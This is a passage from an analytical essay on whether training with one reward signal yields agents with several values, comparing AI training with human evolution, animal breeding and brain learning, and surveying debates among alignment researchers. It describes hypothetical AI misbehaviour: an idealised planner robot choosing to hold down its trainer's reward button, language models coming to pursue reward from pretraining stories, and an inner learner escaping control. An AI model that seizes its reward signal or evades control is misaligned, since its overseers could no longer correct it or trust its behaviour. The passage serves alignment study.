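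*Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Stich's critique of their book, lays out the steps. When a baby cries, an altruistic mother believes that he needs help, and she wants to help. A hedonistic mother has the same belief, which makes her feel bad. She then has to notice that she feels bad and why, and believe that helping will make the feeling stop, before she wants to help. The hedonistic mother therefore has more steps that can go wrong.

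If parents cared for their children only because of how it made them feel, the feeling might fail to appear or be too weak. Sober and Wilson point out that for hedonism to work, a parent must get more pleasure from a thriving child than from chocolate ice cream. Stich replies that fear works the same way, since seeing a tiger has to cause far more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Selection could have given people an ultimate desire to take cover from danger, but it gave them fear instead. Stich adds, crediting the philosopher Edouard Machery, that if a parent has many ultimate desires, those need careful adjustment too, because concern for her child must usually outweigh the others.

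Sober and Wilson also argue that two motives are better than one because each can back up the other. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a child faces mortal danger ten times while growing up, and a parent with one motive helps 95% of the time. The child survives all ten dangers with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the parent instead has two motives that each make her help 95% of the time, and they fail independently, both fail together in only one danger in 400. The child's chance of surviving all ten then rises to about 98%.

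Stich objects that backups have drawbacks. People have only one heart and one liver, although a spare would save lives. With the invented numbers, the second motive would be worth having unless it reduced the number of children a parent could raise by more than about 39%. That assumes the motives fail independently, but both depend on the parent noticing that something is wrong. If she fails to notice 3% of the time, and each motive fails for reasons of its own another 2% of the time, the child's chance of survival rises only to about 73%. The second motive is then not worth having if it reduces the number of children she can raise by a fifth. Sober and Wilson don't estimate the actual reduction, so this part of their argument is inconclusive.

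Stich takes their argument about disappointment more seriously. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hedonistic mother expects 10 units of relief from comforting her crying baby and 4 from shutting the bedroom door. The baby cries all night whatever she does, so comforting him brings her no relief, and after each night she lowers her forecast by a fifth. After five nights it has fallen to about 3.3, less than she expects from shutting the door, so on the sixth night she shuts it. An altruistic mother would keep going back after the same miserable nights, as long as she thought it did the baby some good. Stich notes that a hedonist might instead decide that she had used the wrong method, and try milk instead of rocking. Even so, her care for her child depends on a belief about her own feelings, which experience or a bad theory could destroy.

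Stich defends the hedonist by suggesting that "I will feel bad unless I help" may not be an ordinary belief. People have mental representations that guide what they do and that evidence doesn't revise. Speakers follow rules of grammar that they can't state, and someone with a completely wrong theory of those rules speaks just as well. Some psychologists think children are born with assumptions about how objects behave, and that these still affect people's answers in experiments after those people have learned better physics. Stich calls such representations *sub-doxastic states*. If the hedonistic mother's belief is one of them, even many sleepless nights won't weaken it. She is then as reliable as the altruistic mother, so selection for reliability wouldn't favor either.

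This rescues hedonism, but it makes the hedonistic mother very hard to tell apart from a pluralist. An instrumental desire should disappear when a person stops believing that it serves anything else, which is why the tidying robot's response to the rubbish chute was informative. Someone could convince this mother that helping would bring her no relief and that she would feel no guilt for staying in bed, and she would still want to help. Stich would classify her desire as instrumental because a desire for pleasure produces it, but she will behave almost exactly as if it were ultimate. A drug that removed her distress might make a difference, because a mother who helps only to end pain she already feels would stop, but it wouldn't affect a mother who helps to avoid pain she expects later.

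Stich concludes only that Sober and Wilson's argument leaves the question open, not that parents are egoists. In *Sober & Wilson's evolutionary arguments for psychological altruism* (2011), Armin Schulz replied that their case survives Stich's objections. Stich has since argued in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism* (2016) that even if some people care about others for their own sake, there may be no purely evolutionary explanation for it. If he is right, selection produced the brains that acquired people's ultimate ends but may not have produced all of those ends directly.

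If hedonism is true, and people ultimately pursue only pleasure, the argument for plural values loses part of its support. Human evolution would still show that selecting for one thing, copies of genes, can produce creatures that pursue another, but it wouldn't show that selection can produce creatures with several ends.

### Evolving rewards in a computer

Researchers cannot rerun human evolution to see whether it would always produce many rewards, but they can simulate agents that learn from reward during their lives, then select among the agents or their reward functions by a separate measure of fitness.

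Batali and Grundy (1996) argue in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that an agent that learns needs at least one inborn reward. To improve its behaviour by learning, it needs some way of judging how well its actions turn out. It could learn how to judge, but it would then need another way of judging to guide that learning, and so on, so at some point it has to inherit one. The argument doesn't establish how many rewards the agent must inherit, or how closely they must match fitness.

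David Ackley and Michael Littman had already built agents like this in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1992). Their simulated creatures lived in a world with food and predators, and the only feedback from outside was that some died and others reproduced. Each creature inherited two neural networks. One chose its actions, and the other turned what it sensed into a single number representing how well things were going. The creature learned from that number, and its offspring inherited altered copies of both networks as they had been at its birth. Populations that both evolved and learned did better than populations that did only one.

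Batali and Grundy thought that giving the judging network the creature's health and energy as inputs made the problem too easy, since these determined whether the creature died or reproduced. Their own agents had no such help. They lived in three tiny worlds with sixteen states and four actions each. In one, the state is a row of four binary digits, and each action switches one digit. A row with two 1s raises fitness, and a row with three or four lowers it. In some simulations, the agents evolved ways of judging states that were accurate enough to make learning useful. These judgements were also systematically distorted, and the distortions often helped, for instance by building a good strategy into what the agent liked. In other simulations, learning didn't help in this way, and the results depended heavily on the details of the worlds and agents.

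*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, 2009) gives a cleaner demonstration. It describes an agent in a six-by-six grid, divided by barriers into four rooms. One randomly chosen corner always had food and another always had water. Each time the agent ate, it stopped being hungry for one step and its fitness went up by 1. Drinking didn't increase its fitness, but the agent couldn't eat while it was thirsty, and after a drink it had a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step.

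The agent was a Q-learner, like those Dulberg and colleagues used. Its reward depended only on whether it was hungry and whether it was thirsty, which makes four combinations. Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 ways of assigning numbers between −1 and 1 to those combinations. For each, they simulated lives of 75,000 steps in many randomly drawn worlds and measured the average fitness. The best assignment looked like this.

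| The agent's state | Added to its fitness | Reward it learned from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

The agent spent almost all its time hungry, so the top two rows matter most. They show a penalty of 0.04 per step for thirst, although thirst itself does not reduce fitness. Every reward function that beat the best one based on fitness alone penalised thirst in this way. A penalty of 0.04 worked best, and some other reward functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agent ate too little.

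The penalty helps for the same reason that an apple's sweetness does. Food is at least five squares from water, so an agent rewarded only for eating must pass credit for the meal back through every step before it learns that drinking is useful. An agent penalised for thirst is better off as soon as it drinks. Singh and colleagues describe evolved rewards as turning distant pressures on fitness into immediate pressures on behaviour. They also suggest that penalties encourage exploration. The agent's forecasts of reward start close to zero, so when it is penalised for hunger at every step, the actions it has tried soon look worse than those it hasn't.

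These results don't fit Yudkowsky's main explanation for plural motives, which was that evolution is a poor designer. The experiment tested every reward function on its list, including rewards based on fitness alone, and those did worse. The reward for relieving thirst did better because the agent learned slowly and had a limited life. Q-learning eventually finds the best policy, so with enough time an agent rewarded only for eating would also learn to drink. The results fit Yudkowsky's other explanation much better, which was that early brains could use only short-term desires. They also suggest that a better designer wouldn't be enough to produce creatures that care only about fitness. The creatures would also have to be better learners or be born knowing more.

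In another experiment, Singh and colleagues replaced the food and water with two boxes. A closed box contained food, which escaped if the agent didn't eat it on the step after opening the box. In one version, the boxes were empty for the first half of the agent's life (10,000 steps), so nothing it did in that time could raise its fitness. Of the 54,000 reward functions they tried, the best one for this version gave a hungry agent a smaller penalty for a half-open box than for a closed one. Agents with that reward opened boxes during the period without food, which a biologist who watched only that period would probably call play. When food appeared, they were ready to eat it at once, while agents with the best reward based on fitness alone still had to learn that opening boxes leads to food.

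The rewards for water and open boxes didn't depend on food. If the food disappeared forever, the penalty for thirst would still make it worthwhile for the agent to stay near the water and keep drinking, and the agents in the other experiment did open empty boxes. But the agents may not have been pursuing these things for their own sake, because a Q-learner in a grid of 36 squares mostly has habits and can't invent a new way to open a box when the old one fails. The simulations show how selection on a single measure can lead to rewards for several different things, but not whether those rewards would turn into several values.

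### From one measure to many values

Singh and colleagues found that adaptation happened on two levels. The best reward functions captured what was the same in every world, such as an agent's need for water, while each agent learned what differed between worlds, such as which corner the water was in.

Human motives probably formed in a similar way. Sugar was good food for people's ancestors in almost every generation and place, so genes could make sweetness rewarding. They couldn't have made a particular bakery rewarding, because no bakery lasted long enough or fed enough people to affect which genes spread. A person has to learn to love a bakery, as Byrnes learned to love the Charles River. On this account, selection on one measure, fitness, gave people many inborn rewards, and they developed many values by learning from those rewards.

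The account supports the fourth premise of the argument for plural values, which uses evolution as a precedent. An ancestor's brain learned from sweetness, pain, warmth and smiles, and it received no signal when her genes left more copies than other people's. So the change from one measure, fitness, to many motives happened mostly when natural selection shaped the brain's rewards, before any learning began.

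A trainer who presses a button whenever a tidying robot drops rubbish into a bin skips the stage in which evolution shaped people's inborn rewards. The robot learns directly from one number, which tracks only one thing. To copy what happened to people, the trainer would have to let many robots learn from different inborn rewards, then make altered copies of those that put the most rubbish into bins. After many generations, the robots might find a charged battery or an open door rewarding, although the trainer had counted only rubbish. For the single button to produce a robot with many values too, either the robot's learning would have to tie the same reward to different things in different situations, as shard theory proposes, or the robot would have to build internal rewards of its own during training, which Vamplew and colleagues concede is possible.

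## Is evolution a fair comparison for training an AI?

Many people who worry about AI use human evolution as a guide to what training will produce. The most prominent recent example is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an AI far more intelligent than people would kill everyone. They say that even someone who understood natural selection would have found it very hard to predict that people would like ice cream, sex with contraception, or sucralose, a sweetener with almost no calories. They think it will be just as hard to predict what a powerful AI will want by looking at what its makers trained it to do.

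In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, part of the book's online supplement, they also think it fairly likely that an AI built by gradient descent would go through a stage with "lots of shallow drives", a little like a squirrel, and would end up with a variety of messy goals.

The comparison is fair only if evolution selected for one thing and people ended up pursuing others. Training a network must also resemble selecting genomes, and it must make little difference that AI companies, unlike evolution, can choose what to select for. Critics have challenged each of these claims.

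### Did evolution select for one thing?

Kaj Sotala argues in *Evolution suggests robust rather than fragile generalization of alignment properties* that evolution selects for particular traits, which change with the environment, and that fitness only measures how strongly it selects for them.

His main example is the peppered moth. Suppose 1% of a light moth's offspring survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring. The moth's fitness is 0.01 × 300 = 3. If factory soot blackens the trees, a gene for dark wings might hide moths from birds well enough to raise survival to 1.33%, which gives a fitness of 4. Starting from equal numbers, dark moths will make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations. When the air gets cleaner, light wings become the better camouflage and the process reverses.

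Sotala then imagines breeding moths himself because he likes light ones. Of his 100 moths, 36 carry two copies of a gene for light wings, 16 carry two copies of the dark version, and 48 carry one of each. He lets a moth breed if it looks light enough to him, and each moth that breeds passes on 100 copies.

| Moths | Number | Allowed to breed | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
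| Two light copies | 36 | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 8 | 0 | 800 |

The light version goes from 120 copies to 5,400, so its fitness is 45. The dark version goes from 80 copies to 2,600, so its fitness is 32.5. Sotala thinks it would be odd to say that he was optimising for fitness. He wanted light moths, and the two fitness values only measure how much he favoured them. Fitness would be calculated the same way if birds did the choosing.

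A commenter replied that the causes would be different. If soot blackened Sotala's trees, he would still choose light moths. Selection in the wild kept favouring whichever moths survived and reproduced better, so wild moths became dark and later light again.

The commenter added that the behavior that earns reward can also change in reinforcement learning, especially when agents train against each other. AlphaGo learned Go partly by playing against versions of itself. Early on, it might have won with a tactic that only weak players fall for, but that tactic would have stopped earning reward once its opponents learned to defend against it.

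Sotala answered that AlphaGo was always rewarded for winning, while evolution can completely reverse what it selects for. Some bacteria make a toxin that kills their neighbours and an antidote that protects themselves. Once only immune bacteria are left, the toxin is a waste of energy, so bacteria that stop making it spread. The antidote is then a waste too, so it disappears the same way. Once no bacteria have it, one that makes both can kill its neighbours again. Sotala compares this to rewarding AlphaGo for winning, then for losing, then for winning. But at every stage, the bacteria that spread were the ones that left more copies, so making the toxin is more like a tactic in Go than like winning.

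The traits that evolution favours change over time, but so do the behaviours that training strengthens, so these changes can't show that one process uses a single measure and the other doesn't. The tidying robot's +1 may strengthen turning left towards a can on Monday and backing away from a chair on Tuesday. If changes in what helped moths survive meant that evolution had many targets, changes in what earns the robot its +1 would mean that training with the button has many targets too.

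Another commenter explained why evolution couldn't have avoided selecting for particular traits. If an animal's ancestors lived through both cold and warm periods, selection always favoured long fur in the cold and short fur in the heat. Selecting for fitness always favours whatever has gone along with fitness so far, and the traits an animal ends up with depend partly on what is easy to build. A dragonfly's brain is too small to represent fitness, and a bigger brain would reduce its fitness overall. Turner makes the same point about reward in the reply about the red objects.

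### Did people abandon what evolution selected for?

Sotala argues that people limited their families long before modern contraception, mainly through infanticide and neglect. This challenges the idea that people stopped serving evolution's purpose as soon as technology allowed it. He quotes an anthropology textbook on several South American foraging peoples. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. During one research team's fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide. Foragers also have fewer children than neighbouring farmers, because foragers' children depend on their parents into their teens, while farmers' children soon start working.

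Sotala also points out that a desire for sex could never have been enough for people to reproduce successfully, since a newborn dies unless somebody wants to look after it. He thinks evolution gave people separate desires to have sex, to have children and to care for children, along with desires for art and much else. People weigh these against each other in ways that depend on their circumstances and culture. The desire for children is still common. In a 2022 study he cites, 22% of people neither had children nor wanted any.

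The infanticide figures show that parents have always cared about things besides having as many children as possible, but not that they were acting against their genetic interests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mother who walks from camp to camp has a 90% chance of keeping one small child alive, but if she tries to raise two, each has only a 40% chance of surviving. She will have 0.9 surviving children on average if she raises one, and 0.8 if she tries to raise both.

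The commenter who defended the comparison agreed with most of this. He said the argument from evolution never required people's drives to disappear. People still have the drives that used to lead to many descendants, but in the modern world those drives lead to fewer. Sotala accepted this weaker claim, that a goal can outlive the purpose it served. He rejected the stronger claim that human behaviour has changed beyond recognition since evolution shaped it, and that we should therefore expect the same of AI.

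*Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* goes further and argues that intelligence has been an enormous success by evolution's measure, since there are now billions of people. It says that if clever animals usually became too clever to reproduce, we should find traces of other intelligent species that died out that way, and we don't. One critic replied that natural selection has no target number, so there is no reason to count billions as a success if more were possible. Population size is also weak evidence about motives, because people who wanted only sex, food and company might leave billions of descendants without wanting any.

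Sotala argues that people already had many desires in the environment in which they evolved, so having many values isn't a sign that something went wrong. But he also argues that an AI trained only to care about human wellbeing should stay aligned more reliably than people have, because it wouldn't have been selected for a mixture of competing values. This assumes that training for one thing produces an agent with one value, which the argument for plural values denies.

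### Two levels of learning

Pope thinks the comparison fails for a different reason, which is that evolution and training change different things. His essay *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) is mainly about the *sharp left turn*, a prediction that AI systems will suddenly become capable in many areas at once while the methods that kept them well behaved stop working. Supporters of this prediction often cite the rapid rise of human civilisation. But Pope's account of how evolution works is also relevant to values.

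In his account, one learning process runs inside another. In the outer process, natural selection slightly changes the mix of genes each generation. In the inner process, each animal's brain learns throughout its life. If a brain makes two updates per second and a generation lasts 20 years, a person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each step that evolution takes. When the animal dies, everything it has learned is lost, except what it has passed on through culture.

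Training a neural network has no outer process comparable to evolution, because gradient descent directly changes the network that acts. Pope says that to repeat evolution's result for the same reasons, an AI developer would have to build a learner whose own objective didn't mention human values, put billions of times more optimisation into the learner than into the process that designed it, and then let it run unsupervised. He compares this to a car company that fits landmines as hubcaps, so other car makers have nothing to learn from its explosions.

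Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar argument against Yudkowsky and Soares in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. The three published it on the website of Mechanize, their AI company. Selection can only affect an animal through its genome, which contains very little information compared with its brain and nothing that the animal learned, whereas gradient descent can adjust every weight in a network. They conclude that gradient descent is much less like evolution than like learning in a person's brain, which also changes the connections that determine behaviour.

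They think people usually turn out as their upbringing would suggest. A child who grows up where everyone considers it immoral to lend money at interest will almost certainly come to think so too. This is good evidence that training can instil a particular moral belief, but weaker evidence about what else the child will want, since she will also make friends and develop hobbies and ambitions that nobody set out to teach her.

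Pope also disputes the common description of contraception as a case in which evolution trained humans in one environment and they then behaved differently in another. He argues that evolution supplied a modern person's inborn rewards, but her brain learned from them in the modern world, not on the savannah. In his terms, ancient and modern humans are separate training runs.

A woman born in 1935 was already an adult when the contraceptive pill went on sale. She could use it straight away because she already knew that she wanted sex without a baby. Her trained mind had met something new, and her desires carried over well. They differed from evolution's standard of reproductive fitness, but her brain had never learned from that standard.

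### What could anyone have predicted?

How surprising sucralose seems depends on which of these levels we start from. Someone who knew only that evolution favours copies of genes could hardly have predicted that people would make a sweet powder that doesn't feed them. If they also knew that genes make sweetness rewarding, they could easily have predicted that people would like a harmless chemical that tastes sweet. An AI's trainers are closer to this second position, because they know what they reward. They still have to work out what the agent will come to associate with the reward. The sweetness example makes this look easier than it is, because people can taste sweetness directly.

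The economist Robin Hanson thinks Yudkowsky and Soares's argument leads to an absurd conclusion when applied to our own descendants. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), he argues that they too will change through selection and training, and if neither lets us predict what they will want, we should expect the more powerful among them to kill the rest. Hanson thinks past training probably tells us something about later wants. He also doubts that people's influence over what AIs want has to end early, since people may have a long period in which to respond to and reward what AIs do.

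A reply under his essay said that valuable things can last if people who care about them deliberately create others who care about them too. Most ways of putting pieces of iron together don't make a working engine, but a knowledgeable engineer can change an engine's design without breaking it. Human values might survive change in the same way, but this would depend on how much an AI's trainers understand. Natural selection has no understanding, so we can't learn from human evolution how much difference a little understanding makes.

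Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, points to another difference. Evolution couldn't have made people want inclusive fitness, since nobody had the concept until recently, but a language model learns what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early on, from its pretraining text. It could understand these concepts without caring about them, but Carlsmith thinks that having them so early makes them more likely to shape what the model wants. Carlsmith, who was about to join the AI company Anthropic when he wrote this, still shares Yudkowsky and Soares's concern that AIs built with current methods will have strange motives.

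### How much evidence is one species?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*, objects that Pope demands too close a match between evolution and AI training. He argues that an inner learner only has to be good enough to escape control, whether or not developers build it deliberately and whether or not it does billions of times more optimisation than the outer process. He adds that natural selection does supervise culture to some extent, since religious communities that forbid their members to have children stay small, but that this hasn't kept culture aligned with fitness.

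Mowshowitz also is not reassured by the idea that modern humans are a new training run. If what a mind wants depends on the details of its training, then each new AI could want something different, because developers train each one on different data with different methods.

His most general argument is that human history should make us at least a little less optimistic about AI, because we would surely be more optimistic if civilisation had instead developed gradually over millions of years and people had consciously pursued their genetic fitness. Pope answered that such a world is almost impossible, and that human history is no evidence for a general tendency if evolution's peculiar structure would have produced the same history without one.

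Both can be right, as some invented numbers show. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that powerful learning processes generally produce minds with unintended values, and that if they do, humans were certain to end up with such values. If evolution's two-level structure made that outcome 99% likely even without a general tendency, observing humans should raise your estimate from 50% to only about 50.3%. If the structure made it only 50% likely, observing humans should raise your estimate to about 67%. The strength of the evidence depends on how well we understand why humans turned out as they did.

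Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, doubts that we understand the rise of civilisation well enough. Pope explains it by saying that humans were the first to pass on much of what their brains had learned. Kulveit replies that other animals had ways to do this long before, including teaching and imitation. About 10% of the neurons in two areas of the monkey cortex fire both when a monkey does something and when it sees another do it, which suggests a great deal of capacity for copying. Kulveit thinks the decisive event may have been that culture began to evolve by itself. A critic replied that most of the ways of passing on learning that he lists are far weaker than speech. Kulveit's doubts are a good reason to be cautious about Pope's forecasts of AI progress, but they don't weaken Pope's point that evolution acts on brains through inborn rewards.

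In January 2025 Steven Byrnes reviewed the whole dispute and offered a version of the story without evolution. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* describes his version, in which an intelligent designer called Ev sets up the first humans and then goes away for 100,000 years. If Ev had given people a liking for sweetness because she wanted them to eat fruit, she would come back to find sweet shops and sucralose, even though she had known exactly what she was doing. This version relies on people continuing to learn while she is away, rather than on the designer being blind.

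The more AI systems learn without supervision, the better Ev's story fits them. In his 2023 comments on Pope's essay, Byrnes noted that language models couldn't yet learn autonomously as people do, but said we should expect future ones to. A trainer who installs a robot's reward circuit and sends it to another planet is much more like Ev than one who checks and corrects the robot every evening.

### Breeders, dogs and tigers

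Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers natural selection a fairly weak comparison because people can deliberately shape an AI's training. He prefers the comparison to animal breeding. He thinks humans bred for friendliness and a willingness to accept correction would quite likely have both traits, at least within the current range of human abilities. If the smartest of these friendly humans carefully ran the breeding programme, he thinks it might plausibly keep working until abilities were far beyond today's.

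Duncan Sabien, who works at Yudkowsky and Soares's research institute but was giving his own view, answered with the example of a tiger. Deer can't easily tell orange from green, so selection made tigers hard for deer to see without stopping them from looking bright orange to people. Similarly, breeders can get the trait they select for along with others they fail to notice. Pugs look the way their breeders intended but have trouble breathing. Sabien expects more such surprises from AI, because breeders start from an animal with familiar traits and AI developers don't. If the tidying robot's trainer never visits at night, for example, nothing in training affects what the robot wants to do at night.

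Sabien supports this with a counting argument. Many different systems would pass the same tests, and most of them aren't what the developers had in mind. A critic in the same discussion replied that training a neural network doesn't produce one of these systems at random. It tends to produce simple ones, and separate training runs often end up with similar internal representations. One of Sabien's colleagues answered that the simplest system that fits the data may not be the one the developers wanted. The critic agreed that nobody knows which data would produce the right behaviour. The disagreement was about whether training is unpredictable or predictably produces something the developers didn't intend.

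*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* argues that dogs evolved to be fit in the environments people made for them, not in every possible environment. Similarly, Turner thinks an agent trained on reward learns to handle its training situations rather than to pursue reward everywhere. Compared with wolves, dogs have smaller adrenal glands, lower resting levels of the stress hormone cortisol, and a stronger hormonal response to human faces. Most breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked.

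The essay recognises that friendly dogs might not stay harmless if they became vastly more intelligent. For example, they might replace their owners with artificial ones who played with them more. It also says that no single comparison captures everything that matters about training, as the table shows.

| Process | What it changes | What decides success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural selection | Genomes | Survival and reproduction, which nobody chose |
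| Animal breeding | Genomes | The breeder |
| Learning in a brain | Connections in the brain | Inborn rewards, which the learner can't choose |
| Gradient descent on a network | The network's weights | The trainer |

Gradient descent shares one feature with breeding and another with learning in a brain, while natural selection has neither. The essay infers that training should work better than breeding because it is more precise, and better than human upbringing because parents can't stop cruelty or cheating from sometimes feeling good to a child. This assumes that the trainer can recognise what deserves a reward, and the tiger example casts doubt on that assumption.

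### Wrong values and several values

People use evolution to support two different predictions, that trained agents will have the wrong values and that they will have several. These predictions are separate, because a robot could have one wrong value, such as caring only about its button, or several values that its trainer hoped for, such as clean floors, safe corridors and politeness.

The comparison with animal breeding is mostly about whether an AI ends up with the wrong values, rather than whether it has several. Dogs bred for friendliness still want food, walks and a warm place to sleep, but wolves wanted most of these things before anyone bred them, so this doesn't show that selecting for one trait creates several values. Reinforcement learning similarly starts with a language model that already has whatever wants it picked up from human writing.

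The critic's point about simplicity might affect both predictions. If training favours the simplest agent that earns reward, it may be more likely to produce one value than many. A desire for clean rooms is certainly shorter to describe than separate desires for clean floors, full bins and open doors. But a robot with only that desire has to work out how each bin and door will help, and it might be simpler for a network to learn to like each one directly. Nobody in this exchange measured which is simpler for a network.

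Carlsmith's point about concepts also threatens both predictions. On Yudkowsky's account, early animals needed many short-term desires partly because they couldn't represent fitness. A language model has concepts of reward and of what its developers want before it receives its first reward. One reason evolution produced many motives therefore doesn't apply to it, and it could acquire a single broad aim, though this doesn't show that training would favour one.

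Pope's distinction between evolution and learning within a lifetime is the most serious problem for the prediction that training on a single signal produces several values. In the simulations by Singh and colleagues, the reward for relieving thirst came from the search over reward functions, and the agent's own learning didn't add a second reward. If gradient descent is more like learning in a brain, then evolution is the wrong precedent for it. The brain is an imperfect comparison too, since it seems to start with several inborn rewards rather than a single signal.

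AI developers do run something like the outer process, though. They try one reward, look at the agents it produces, then add a penalty or a bonus and train again. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise say that people building AI play the part of natural selection, not of an engineer. Pope rejects this version too, because programmers make choices for reasons that have nothing to do with how evolution works. That is a good objection if the question is how fast AI will improve, but it matters less here. The thirst reward appeared because the search kept whatever worked best, and developers often do the same.

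A company that revised its tidying robot's reward in this way would probably end up rewarding a charged battery and an undamaged wall as well as rubbish in the bin. Its robots might then come to care about all three, much as people care about sugar and smiles. Evolution is a reasonable precedent for that company, but a poor one for a trainer who only ever rewards rubbish in the bin.

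## When training produces an agent that pursues reward

A robot rewarded only for putting rubbish in the bin might come to value only the reward itself. Turner's argument that this is unlikely covers model-free methods, where the policy usually never sees the reward and so can't use it to make decisions. Planning agents do use reward, or a forecast of it, to choose actions. Language models have read about reward before they are trained with it, so they could learn to pursue it.

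### Agents that plan for reward

AIXI, the idealised planner that Turner accepts as an exception, considers every computer program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far. It halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, then takes the action with the highest expected total reward. No real computer could run it, but a small example shows how it differs from a robot trained with REINFORCE.

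Suppose only two programs fit what an AIXI robot has seen. In the shorter one, the +1 rewards come from rubbish landing in bins. In the other, which is two bits longer, they come from the trainer's button, whoever presses it. The robot therefore gives them weights of 80% and 20%. Tidying would earn 10 either way. Holding the button down would earn 100 if the second program is right and nothing otherwise, which averages 20. So the robot chooses to hold the button down, although it has never touched it. A REINFORCE robot would have to press the button by accident before the reward for pressing it could affect its behavior.

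AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that plays chess, shogi and Go, plans in a more practical way. It looks ahead through possible moves, and a neural network estimates how likely it is to win from each position it reaches. Where the search reaches the end of a game, the program uses the actual result instead of an estimate. If the network gives a high estimate for capturing a bishop, but the search finds that the capture lets the opponent force checkmate a few moves later, the program avoids it. Its successor MuZero learns its own model of the game, including the rewards, and plans with that.

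Turner and Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, have argued over whether AlphaZero pursues reward. Gwern says it does, because a long enough search would reach the end of every line of play and replace all the network's estimates with real results. Turner replies that the network might have learned to favour something that correlated with winning, such as capturing pieces. He would agree with Gwern if most of AlphaZero's strength came from searching over actual rewards.

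Gwern's argument is stronger for board games. He notes that programs of this kind will give up pieces or territory when they are ahead, because their reward depends only on winning and not on the margin. A program that wanted territory for its own sake wouldn't do that. Turner's point is more convincing outside games. An AI deciding whether to invent a new kind of microscope can't look up the reward for the idea, so it must rely on a learned forecast, which experience may correct slowly or never.

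AlphaZero also provides little evidence about whether an agent would press a button that gave it reward without a win. It prefers reward to captured pieces, but its search contains only a board, where reward and winning are the same event and no move changes a number in the computer's memory. AIXI, by contrast, receives reward as an input from the world, so it can discover other ways to get it.

### A model-free method can train a planner

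Gwern also objects that limiting the claim to model-free methods doesn't protect it, because such a method can produce a network that learns and plans for itself.

His example is an agent that chooses between two levers, where the left gives a reward of 1 and the right gives 0. A trainer uses REINFORCE on a simple network with no memory until it almost always pulls left, then stops training and swaps the rewards. The network keeps pulling left because it learned an action that used to be rewarded. Even if training restarts, each left pull earns 0, which leaves the network unchanged. If the network pulls right 1% of the time, it will take about 100 pulls on average to get a reward.

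The trainer uses the same method on a network that has a memory and can see its past rewards, and swaps the levers many times during training. After training, the network still adapts even if the trainer freezes its weights. After a swap, it pulls the wrong lever a few times and then switches.

An invented example shows why the network waits before switching levers. Suppose the good lever gives a reward 80% of the time and the bad one 20%, and the network has learned that there is a 1% chance that the levers have just swapped. A miss is four times as likely from the bad lever. After three misses in a row, the chance that the levers have swapped is about 39%, and after four it is about 72%. An agent that wants the most reward should switch after the fourth miss, and training pushes the network towards doing that. Nothing in REINFORCE itself represents a lever or a swap. Gwern compares this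 to evolution, which can't plan but produced people who plan ahead in Go because they want to win.

The lever game shows that a model-free method can produce an agent that tracks reward. But this result depends on two conditions that the tidying robot doesn't meet. The network must see its rewards, and which actions are rewarded must change often enough that a fixed habit does badly. Language models that write code come closer to meeting these conditions, since they can often run tests and see the scores, and different tasks have different graders. We also can't tell from the lever game whether the agent wants reward or wants to do the task, because getting reward is the whole task.

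Gwern goes further and says that people and language models optimise for reward. People are the obvious difficulty for this claim, because they plan, at least for important decisions, yet some die for others and many say they would refuse the experience machine. A cognitive neuroscientist who joined the discussion suggested that people do optimise for reward, but badly. They picture a few vivid outcomes and roughly average how good each one feels, so the thought of a grieving family outweighs years of bliss in the machine. He expects more capable agents to pursue reward more strictly. A reader answered that some very rational people give up reward when it conflicts with what they hold dear.

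A simpler explanation of the human case is that people judge their plans by what they have learned to care about. A child who has come to look forward to visits from a grandmother who brings cake can rate a visit highly when planning her weekend, without working out how much cake she will get. Planning then makes her better at arranging visits. Whether planning makes an agent pursue reward depends on what it uses to score its plans.

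### Models that have read about reward

In late 2025, Turner reassessed his essay in light of language models. He still holds that nothing in the definition of reinforcement learning makes an agent want reward, and that reward functions in realistic settings don't represent goals. But he withdrew one argument for expecting agents not to seek reward.

In 2022, Turner reasoned that reward strengthens the computations that lead to it, so a desire for reward could become an agent's main goal only if it formed early in training, when the agent wouldn't yet know what reward is. That seems true of people, who come to love their friends long before they hear about the brain's reward system, but language models begin reinforcement learning already able to discuss reward and agents that seek it. Turner says he hadn't understood this at the time and had mostly been picturing a robot and a "+1" button.

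A language model given its first coding task may already have some tendency to think about how its code will be scored. If this tendency improves its score, training only has to strengthen it, which is much easier than creating it from nothing. The same is true of every other tendency the model learned from its pretraining text, such as wanting to help the user. Early knowledge of reward therefore makes reward-seeking more likely, but doesn't make it the most likely outcome.

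Turner gives two further reasons for thinking reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Pretraining text is full of stories in which clever AIs try to get reward, and a model that represents itself as a clever AI may behave the same way. He also now thinks giving a language model a chosen goal is much easier than he expected, and a developer might choose reward, either by telling the model to maximise it or by training the model on tasks that include that instruction. If the stories were the cause, the pursuit of reward would come from the pretraining text and not from the scalar signal.

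### Reward optimization and specification gaming

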